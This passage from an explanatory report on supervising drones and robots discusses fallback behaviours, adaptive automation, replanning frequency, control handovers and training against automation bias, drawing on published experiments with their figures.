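| Loiter (circle in one area) | A working engine, fuel and clear air all round | Other aircraft or high ground are close, or the engine is failing |
| Stop | Brakes and somewhere safe to stand | The vehicle is in traffic or is blocking the only way out |
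| Return home | A known position, a clear route and enough energy for the trip | The route has changed, or a headwind makes the trip too long |

No single behaviour is safe in every emergency. During the San Francisco power cut, stopping may have kept each robotaxi from crashing, but the stationary cars added to the congestion. In the Duke experiment, an automatic return along the original route would have sent the drone towards an exit it could no longer use.

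An MIT system for supervising a team of vehicles combines several of these behaviours. In *The Impact of Human–Automation Collaboration in Decentralized Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Control*, Cummings, How and colleagues explain that a vehicle with time to spare can loiter near its last task until the next one is due. Every vehicle has to return to refuel before it runs out, and the planning software can't break this rule to fit in another target. If the radio link drops, the vehicles carry on with their plans. But the software doesn't allow for uncertainty about a vehicle's own condition, so a vehicle with a fuel leak could run out before its planned return.

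A drone that has to fly home can only hover for a time

t = B − D / v − R

where B is the flying time left in the battery, D is the distance home, v is the speed over the ground on the way back and R is a reserve. Suppose a drone is 600 metres from home with five minutes of battery left, flies at 10 metres per second and keeps a minute in reserve. Its operator has three minutes to think. A headwind that halves its speed on the way back cuts this to two minutes. If rubble has blocked the way home, nobody knows D, so the operator can't be sure how long the drone can wait.

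### Slowing down

A vehicle that can't stop may still be able to slow down, which helps more than one might expect. If the operator first sees an obstacle at a distance s, the time available before the vehicle has to brake is

t = (s − v² / 2a) / v

where v is the vehicle's speed and a is how quickly it can lose speed. A drone flying at 10 metres per second that can shed 5 metres per second each second needs 10 metres to stop. If its operator sees a wall 30 metres ahead, that leaves two seconds to decide. At half the speed, the drone needs only 2.5 metres to stop, and the operator has 5.5 seconds.

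*Human Machine Autonomy in Medical and Humanitarian Logistics* (2025) reports early results from certified drone pilots on test flights between hospitals, cancer centres and test ranges in New York State. Flights with more autonomy tended to be slower and to stay closer to their waypoints, but they were also less efficient. The pilots' performance and situation awareness hardly differed between levels of autonomy, though the study included so few highly autonomous flights that it could easily have missed a difference.

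### A waiting vehicle still takes attention

*Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles* (Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser, 2009) describes a simulation in which one operator supervised a drone and a ground vehicle. The ground vehicle stopped whenever it met an obstacle or reached a place to inspect, and its status bar flashed. The operator then looked at the picture from the vehicle and pressed "Continue" or "Re-route". In the main experiment, operators took a little over four seconds on average to respond to these stops. A vehicle that kept moving at 10 metres per second would have travelled more than 40 metres in that time.

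The stops also made it harder to notice other events. In a preliminary experiment, 16 people had to press a key whenever an icon on the map jumped. They noticed 35% of the jumps that happened while they were working with the drone, but only 13% of those that happened while the ground vehicle was signaling for help. The flashing bar may have distracted them, or they may have been busy with the stopped vehicle. Either way, the alert for a vehicle that can safely wait probably shouldn't be as insistent as the alert for one that is about to crash.

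### Changing the level of automation during a mission

Adaptive automation changes how much it does in response to events or the operator's state. *Assessing operator strategies for real-time replanning of multiple unmanned vehicles* (Clare, Maere and Cummings, 2012) distinguishes it from adjustable autonomy, in which the operator makes the change.

The computer needs a signal that the operator could use more help. Parasuraman and his co-authors describe several options, including critical events, poor performance, bodily signals and a model that predicts when people will struggle. Events are the simplest trigger. For example, a drone's computer could take over route planning when an engine warning appears. But designers have to anticipate each event, and the computer will take over even if the operator is coping. Measuring the operator's performance or bodily signals avoids the second problem,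 but the measurements may be wrong.

The main experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues used performance as the trigger. Sixteen people each carried out twelve five-minute missions in which they identified targets seen by the drone, dealt with the ground vehicle's stops, answered radio calls and watched for icons that moved on the map. The computer could take over identifying the targets. There were three conditions:

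- In the "manual" condition, the operator identified all the targets.
- In the static condition, the computer took over identification halfway through every mission.
- In the adaptive condition, the computer took over halfway through only if the operator had noticed fewer than half of the map changes so far.

Both vehicles followed planned routes in all three conditions, so the "manual" condition was also supervisory control.

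| Mean result | "Manual" | Static | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map changes noticed, second half | 22.6% | 42.9% | 57.8% |
| Correct answers about the situation, second half | 29.7% | 58.2% | 65.6% |
| Workload, whole mission (0 to 100) | 42.5 | 32.5 | 23.8 |

All of the differences were statistically significant except the one in correct answers between the static and adaptive conditions. In the adaptive condition, people noticed about 35% more map changes than in the static condition. (The article also gives this improvement as 54%, which doesn't match its own averages.)

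However, the adaptive aid rarely behaved differently from the static aid. It came on for everyone when the radio task was hard. When the task was easy, it came on for all but three people the first time and all but one the second time. So in 60 of the 64 adaptive missions, operators got the same help at the same moment as in the static condition. Excluding the people who didn't get the aid did not change the statistical results.

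Adaptation probably did not cause the improvement, because the help was nearly always the same. The difference in map changes noticed was between two and three of the 16 that each person could have noticed, so it may be due to chance despite the significance test. The experiment is good evidence that a busy supervisor benefits from help with identifying targets, but very weak evidence for adjusting that help to the individual.

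### When the computer switches at the wrong moment

Automatic switching can also cause mode confusion. An operator who does not realize that the computer has just handed back the job of choosing routes will leave that job undone.

The computer may also misjudge what the operator needs. An operator who isn't pressing anything may have time to spare or may have missed a problem. In Cummings and Mitchell's experiment with four drones, most of the time drones spent waiting came when the operator was doing nothing about a drone that needed attention. An adaptive system that treated inactivity as spare capacity would have given those operators more work when they had already lost track of the situation.

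Another risk is that a task will switch back and forth between the operator and the computer. Suppose the computer takes over a task whenever the operator is busy more than 70% of the time. An operator whose workload hovers between 68% and 72% would keep losing the task and getting it back. Designers can prevent this by using two thresholds, so that the computer takes the task above 70% and returns it only below 50%.

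Parasuraman and his co-authors avoided most of these difficulties. A spoken and written message announced the aid, which came on at most once per mission, stayed on until the end and never took over the steering. These precautions are sensible, but they left the riskier kinds of switching untested. Asking the operator's permission first would prevent surprises, but it would add a question when the operator is busiest.

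### Calling a play

Under delegation, the operator decides what to hand over and in how much detail. Miller and Parasuraman (2007), in *Designing for flexible interaction between humans and automation*, argue that supervisory control is rarely as flexible as giving a task to another person. Their model is a sports team's playbook. A captain can call a play without telling each player where to run, but can still change part of the play.

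For the drone in the damaged building, a play might be "inspect the control panel". The computer would fill in the route, the height and the camera angle. An operator in a hurry could accept all of these, while one who knew that a corridor was full of smoke could rule out that corridor and leave the rest to the computer, without placing every waypoint.

The computer can also check whether a play is working. *Lessons Learned and Future Direction of a Teaming Interface* (2022) describes IMPACT, a prototype control station for defending a base. When the operator sends a vehicle to a building, the software finds a route around no-fly zones and warns the operator if the vehicle won't arrive on time. This helps in an emergency because a late vehicle may be the first sign of a problem that no alarm covers. *Meaningful guidance of unmanned aerial vehicles in dynamic environments* proposes a similar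 arrangement for military pilots, who would assign tasks to accompanying drones instead of steering them.

### When no play fits

Prepared plays are least useful in situations that their designers didn't foresee. Researchers tested a mild version of this problem with a simulated game of capture the flag, in which one person supervised up to eight robots against a team of the same size. The operator couldn't predict whether the opponents would attack or defend. People won more often and finished sooner when they could call plays. In a second experiment, people did best when they could both call plays and send robots to individual waypoints, though this raised their workload slightly.

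These results support keeping the detailed commands available alongside the plays. But the designers knew that the opponents might attack or defend, so the opponents' choice was less of a surprise than a collapsed ceiling would be. A better test would introduce an event that suits none of the plays, after the plays have worked well for an hour. By then, operators might use the closest play even though it doesn't suit the event, or might have forgotten how to work without plays.

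An operator can also direct a planner to places it might otherwise overlook. The MIT planner looked only four waypoints ahead when searching for targets, so it could neglect distant areas. An operator could add a search task in one of them, and the planner would choose which vehicle to send. Cummings and colleagues found that human guidance improved the system's performance by up to 50%, but did not significantly improve tasks that depended on fast, precise calculation. This suggests letting the operator choose the destination in an emergency and having the computer plan the route.

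### How often should the planner ask?

Planning software can produce a new plan every few seconds, much faster than anyone can judge one. If the operator takes c seconds to check a plan and the software proposes one every I seconds, checking takes up c / I of the operator's time. At ten seconds per check, a proposal every 30 seconds would take up a third of the operator's time, while one every two minutes would take up about 8%.

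Cummings, Clare and Hart (2010), in *The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling*, tested this with the same simulation Hart used for the four-hour missions. The computer prompted operators to look at a new plan every 30, 45 or 120 seconds if it had one it rated better than the current plan. Operators could also replan whenever they liked. In the meantime, the vehicles carried out the last approved plan and could swap tasks among themselves, so none had to stop and wait for the operator.

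Rapid replanning raised workload and made the whole team of vehicles perform worse. Operators who ignored the prompts and replanned more often on their own made both problems worse, while those who followed the prompts had a lower workload and better results. About 35% of participants found the planner frustrating.

Part of the explanation may be that redirecting a vehicle halfway through a trip wastes the first half. But the operators chose how often to replan, so poor results could also have led to more replanning. An operator whose mission is going badly has more reason to keep looking for a better plan.

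Clare, Maere and Cummings then let 29 people use a dial to set how often they were prompted, from once per second to once every six minutes, or to turn the prompts off. Each person carried out three 15-minute missions, which started with prompts every 30, 45 or 120 seconds. People used the dial in 62% of the missions but tended to stay near the starting value. In missions that started with prompts every 30 seconds, the median of the average settings was still 30 seconds.

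Operators found the fewest targets, and tracked them for the least time, when the dial started at 30 seconds. Yet the starting value made no significant difference to how often they looked at new plans, so the prompts themselves may have contributed to the poorer results by interrupting other work. Clare and colleagues found that operators were about equally busy at every starting value, unlike when the pace was fixed, but letting them adjust the pace did not improve overall performance. Many people keep the setting they are given, so designers need to choose a good starting value.

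A fixed interval also works poorly in emergencies. If a corridor collapses five seconds after the last prompt, a computer that prompts every two minutes will not suggest a detour for another 115 seconds unless the operator asks. It would make more sense to prompt at once when the current plan becomes impossible, and to save suggestions for small improvements until the operator is less busy.

### Handing over direct control

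Some problems still need direct steering, such as when a drone has caught a cable on its leg. If the vehicle can hold its position, it should do so before the handover, so that the operator doesn't have to take over and avoid a collision at the same time. Students in the Delft crawler simulation had to do both, because pulling back a joystick gave them control of a vehicle that was still moving.

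Before taking over, the operator needs to see how fast the vehicle is moving, which way it is facing, what is nearby and what the computer is currently commanding. The computer's command is easy to leave out, but it matters when, for example, a drone has to lean into a steady wind to hover. If the joystick directly sets the drone's angle, an operator who takes over with the stick centred will level the drone, and the wind will carry it away. The China Airlines captain faced a similar but much more dangerous problem when he switched off an autopilot that had been holding his aircraft's wings level.

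The operator's controls also have to match the vehicle's current settings. At Nogales, the second console took over with its lever in the position that cut off the fuel. Software could refuse such a switch until the levers matched. It could also introduce the operator's command gradually:

u = (1 − k) × c + k × h

where c is the computer's command, h is the operator's, and k rises from 0 to 1 during the handover. This avoids a sudden jerk, but if k takes a second to rise evenly, the operator has only half of the control after half a second. That could be too little for someone who has taken over to avoid a wall that the computer hasn't detected. An emergency takeover may need to be immediate, with the gradual version kept for a vehicle that is already safe.

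The operator should have to make a deliberate movement or press a button to take control, and the display should then show who has it. If the operator lets go of the stick or the radio link fails, the vehicle should go back to holding its position instead of repeating the last command.

When the operator returns control to the computer after steering a drone around a corner, the old route may begin with a straight line through a wall. The computer should work out a new route from where the drone is now and show it to the operator before the drone moves.

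### "Two metres left"

The operator often doesn't need a joystick. If the drone is too close to a door frame, a command such as "move two metres left" solves the problem without a handover. The computer keeps the drone steady, checks the space against its map and holds position again at the end. If the link drops halfway, the drone can still finish the movement. A "Pause" command is simpler still and doesn't commit the operator to any course of action. The "Continue" and "Re-route" buttons on the simulated ground vehicle worked similarly. The operator chose an action with one press, and the computer did the driving.

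Small commands can still go wrong. "Left" could mean the drone's left or the left of the screen, and these are opposite when the drone is facing the bottom of the map. The pilots who landed the Army's Hunter by hand had the same difficulty whenever the aircraft flew towards them. Showing a faint outline of the drone at its destination before it moves would let the operator catch the mistake. A drone that has lost its position fix can't measure two metres reliably, so an operator with a clear camera picture may do better with the joystick.

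Language models make it practical to give such commands in ordinary words, including commands that aren't on a menu. An operator could tell a drone to back out slowly and wait by the last door. But people leave out details, especially in a hurry, and the software may pick the wrong door. While the drone is hovering safely, the computer can draw the route it has inferred and wait for approval. There is no time for that when the drone is about to hit something, so "stop" should have its own button.

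## Does practice in manual control prepare supervisors for emergencies?

A drone with a cable caught on its leg may need manual control, and its supervisor may not have used the joysticks for months. One way to prepare supervisors is to teach them all to fly by hand first. According to Duke University, the US Department of Defense largely kept this approach as its drones became more autonomous. Its pilots typically went through a general flight school before they trained on a particular drone.

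Training in manual control is expensive. Even in Duke's small reactor experiment, the lab paid participants $25 for supervisor training alone, $40 for joystick training alone and $50 for both, because the longer programmes took more of their time.

### What joystick practice might teach

Someone who has flown a drone by hand knows how far it drifts after the stick is centred and how it leans into a wind. That knowledge should help a supervisor place sensible waypoints and recognise when the drone is responding oddly, and it should help even more if the automation fails and the supervisor has to steer. *Collaborative Work with Highly Automated Marine Navigation Systems* cites the official report on Air France Flight 447, which listed a lack of training in manual handling at high altitude among the causes of the crash. The airlines' trade body, IATA, has since warned that constant use of automation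 could make pilots slower to recover an aircraft, and guidelines recommend regular practice in flying by hand.

On the other hand, joystick practice takes training time away from planning routes and finding faults, and skill with a stick doesn't help anyone work out which corridor leads out of a building. Manual practice may also create competing habits, so that a good joystick pilot grabs the sticks when it would be better to press "Pause". That could be why Zhou and colleagues found that the Duke participants who trained in both modes were worse at choosing the right action at the right time.

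### Searching pictures with software that makes mistakes

*The Impact of Increasing Autonomy on Training Requirements* (Cummings, Huang and colleagues, 2019) examined a different job, searching for targets in a simulated drone mission, and tested whether operators could skip basic skill training for it. With the least automation, operators searched the images themselves, while with the most, software presented its best guess at a target, which was occasionally wrong.

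Skill training did not affect search time. Novices who had both the training and the automated search misclassified more targets, which Cummings and colleagues interpret as a sign of automation bias. This is surprising, since one would expect training to help people catch the software's mistakes. Perhaps it made them more confident in the whole system, including the unreliable part.

More experienced operators made significantly fewer misclassifications when the software was wrong. But experience includes much more than basic skill training. Experienced operators may have seen software fail before, and they may have been more careful to begin with. The experiment is a reason to doubt that basic training protects novices from bad advice. It provides little evidence about steering, because the errors were in judging targets.

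### Learning to land a Predator

An experiment at Colorado State University appears to favour manual practice. Blitch (2012), in *Implications for Automation Assistance in Unmanned Aerial System Operator Training*, taught 20 students to fly a simulated Predator. They practised slowing down in level flight, then turning through 180 degrees, then descending in a straight line, with 20 one-minute trials of each. For half the students, an autopilot handled the throttle and pitch (how far the nose points up or down) during the turns, so they only had to steer left or right. All the students flew the other two exercises entirely by hand.

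The students then did a new task, making five landing attempts each without the autopilot, with two descending turns on the way to the runway. The simulator scored how far they strayed from the ideal path.

| Average error score | Autopilot help in training | Manual training throughout |
|---|---|---|
| Height, first landing | 283 | 195 |
| Height, last landing | 132 | 111 |
| Height, all five landings | 186 | 124 |
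| Position over the ground, approach | 123 | 103 |
| Position over the ground, final leg | 100 | 85 |

Only the difference in height error across all five landings was statistically significant. This difference is consistent with the assisted students' training, because height depends mainly on pitch and throttle, which they had practised in 40 trials instead of 60.

However, the manual group may simply have had better pilots from the start. In the first exercise, before anyone had used the autopilot, students in that group met the simulator's standard in an average of 5.7 of their 20 trials, compared with 1.3 in the other group. This difference narrowly missed statistical significance. No student in either group ever landed well enough to meet the standard.

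Blitch tested whether people fly worse by hand after training with automation. Even if that effect is real, it doesn't show whether people supervise better after training by hand, which is what an employer needs to know when deciding whether to send supervisors to flight school. To find out, experimenters have to give joystick practice to some supervisors and not others, and then put both groups through the same emergency, as the Duke lab did.

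The thesis is still relevant to supervisors who may have to take over. If a takeover requires several controls at once, trainees should practise them together. Phasing out automation during training may not be enough. In earlier experiments that Blitch describes, Clegg and colleagues taught people to run a simulated orange juice plant. Automation helped beginners at first, but people who had trained with automation that came on by itself did worse when they lost it, even if the trainers had withdrawn it gradually.

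### What pilots forget

People can also lose manual skills. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) describes a 1971 study in which pilots trained until they were proficient and then stopped flying for four months. Their ability to scan the instruments and work the controls held up well, but their memory for procedures, their sense of where the aircraft was and their ability to recognise abnormal situations deteriorated significantly.

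Airline pilots still fly, but automation does much of their work. Casner and colleagues tested 16 Boeing 747 pilots, with an average of almost 18,000 flying hours, in a full simulator. Only two said they ever practised with both the autopilot and the flight director's on-screen guidance turned off. Even so, the 16 pilots flew reasonably well by hand. During the arrival phase, they strayed from an assigned speed 15% of the time without either aid and 8% of the time on autopilot, a difference that was not significant.

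The 16 pilots did much worse when they had to navigate without the flight computer, using radio beacons and paper charts. Six failed to fly the published heading after abandoning a landing, and three descended below the minimum altitude. Only one pilot completed the whole exercise without a significant error. All had learned this kind of navigation early in their careers, but none still practised it.

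The experimenters also introduced three instrument faults and secretly disabled the warnings that would normally have identified them.

| Fault | Checked other instruments | Diagnosed the fault | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altimeter lagging | 69% | 81% | 75% strayed from their altitude |
| Heading indicator wrong | 63% | 56% | 38% strayed from their heading |
| All airspeed readings wrong | 94% | 94% | 94% triggered the stall warning |

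Nearly all of the pilots noticed that something was wrong, but many failed to find the cause or deal with it in time. Fifteen of the 16 pilots diagnosed the airspeed fault, which resembled the one on Flight 447, but 15 also came close enough to a stall to trigger the warning, and eight triggered it at least four times. At the first warning, 14 pilots lowered the nose but only five added thrust.

Casner and colleagues did not test the same pilots earlier in their careers, so some of these weaknesses may not be due to forgetting. But the results match those of the 1971 study, which tested people before and after a break. Together, the two studies suggest that occasional practice at steering is enough if the supervisor once learned to steer well, but that navigation and diagnosis need more frequent practice.

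Pilots may be able to keep up some of their mental skills by following what the automation does. They made more errors in the navigation test if their thoughts had wandered more often (r = 0.56). This is only a correlation, and attentive people may just be better navigators. Still, it would take little effort for a drone supervisor to work out a route now and then before looking at the computer's suggestion.

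### Practising failures

Letting automation fail during training affects trainees much more than telling them it can fail. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey trained engineering students to supervise a spacecraft's simulated life support system. An automated aid raised an alarm when a fault occurred, diagnosed it and recommended a repair. The experimenters warned all the students that the aid might fail and told them to check it. The aid missed two of the ten training faults for half of the students, and the experimenters made sure those students found out.

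During the 100-minute test, the aid worked perfectly for the first nine faults and then missed the tenth. Of the students who had only received the warning, 80% failed to notice this fault before it became extremely serious, compared with 18% of those who had experienced failures in training. The second group had also checked the system more often while everything appeared normal.

When the aid missed another fault later in the test, the two groups failed to notice at similar rates, 22% and 18%. Apparently, one bad experience had taught the first group to keep checking. Failure practice lets trainees have that experience in a simulator instead of on a real mission.

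However, what the students learned was specific to the kind of failure they had experienced. For the last fault, the aid raised the alarm correctly but gave the wrong diagnosis, and 74% of the students ordered the wrong repair. Those who had experienced missed alarms in training were about as likely to make this mistake as those who had not. In an earlier experiment, which Bahner and colleagues describe, trainees who had seen false diagnoses checked later diagnoses more carefully but didn't watch the system more closely between alarms. Training therefore needs to include both missed alarms and wrong diagnoses.

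Checking the readings is also not enough. A fifth of the students who followed the wrong diagnosis had looked at all the information they needed to reject it. The students needed practice in interpreting the readings as well as a reason to look at them.

A review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, is more pessimistic, concluding that simple practice can't overcome complacency and that training can't prevent automation bias, even in experts. This is consistent with the benefit that Bahner and colleagues found, since two failures during training made missed faults much less common but did not eliminate them, and did nothing to prevent mistakes about the diagnosis. They tested participants on the same day as the training, so the benefit might fade over months of reliable automation.

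Repeating the same few failures may not help much either. Casner and colleagues found that pilots whose airline training included puzzling instrument readings did no better with the three instrument faults. They suggest the training may have covered only a few familiar failures, so pilots would learn to recognise those but not to diagnose unfamiliar ones.

### What should a multi-drone pilot have to prove?

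ASSURE's 2022 proficiency study for the US Federal Aviation Administration calls the person in charge of several drones a "supervisor" instead of a pilot, which suggests testing that person on much more than flying skill.

The researchers couldn't say exactly what such a test should measure. They identified workload, situation awareness and attention as critical, but they didn't know how much each mattered, alone or in combination. Few of the earlier experiments they reviewed had measured spatial ability, working memory or control of attention. Participants in those experiments generally had no drone certificate or piloting experience, so the results are a poor basis for deciding what a licence should require.

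The ASSURE team wrote 38 examples of unexpected events and ten examples of distractions for delivery drones. An examiner could turn these into a practical test by choosing several without telling the candidate which ones, then scoring both the candidate's diagnosis and response.

Regulators also have to decide how often to repeat the test. According to Casner and colleagues, US rules in 2014 let a pilot with no passengers go almost two years without flying under visual flight rules, but only six months under the more mentally demanding instrument rules. Drone regulators could similarly require refresher training in diagnosis more often than in steering.

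Computers might eventually help assess supervisors from the way they work. In *Determining Novice and Expert Status in Human–Automation Interaction Through Hidden Markov Models*, French, Cummings and colleagues (2024) used records from a real-time strategy game to model expert and novice behaviour. They used hidden Markov models, as Zhou and colleagues did for the Duke participants. The experts' behaviour needed fewer hidden states, which French and colleagues interpret as a more efficient strategy. Experts concentrated on attacking, and novices on setting up the game.

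A trainer could use such a model to notice that someone is still working like a beginner, even if their missions succeed. Using it as a licence test would be risky, because a supervisor who has stopped checking the automation might also show a simple, efficient pattern, and skill at a game doesn't guarantee skill in emergencies. Before relying on the model, a regulator would need evidence that it predicts how people respond to failures they haven't seen before.

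### Training for the right emergency

Joystick practice most plausibly prepares supervisors to steer, and they need it if they might ever have to take over manually. It may also help them recognise when a vehicle is responding abnormally. If the vehicle can always stop safely and small commands are enough to move it, a long course in manual flying is hard to justify.

To learn diagnosis, trainees need to practice with faults they don't expect, including some that trigger no alarm and some that the computer misidentifies. They should have to explain what they think is wrong before they act, because otherwise a lucky guess looks the same as a correct diagnosis.

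Choosing the right mode is a separate skill from operating in each one. Someone who practises with a joystick in the morning and waypoints in the afternoon learns to use both but may never have to choose between them. Even practice that includes switching may not make people safer. In *Learning effects in variable autonomy human-robot systems* (2023), participants drove a robot with adjustable autonomy. They finished faster on the fifth run than on the first but had about as many collisions.

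For the indoor drone, a trainer could run several missions in which its icon stops in the same place on the map. In one, rubble is blocking the corridor, so the trainee should leave the drone hovering and draw a new route. In another, a cable has caught on the drone's leg, and the trainee needs the joysticks or a very small movement command. In a third, the drone has lost its position fix and is drifting towards a wall, so it needs manual control at once. If the trainer shuffles the missions and doesn't say in advance which is next, the trainee has to find out what has happened before choosing the controls.
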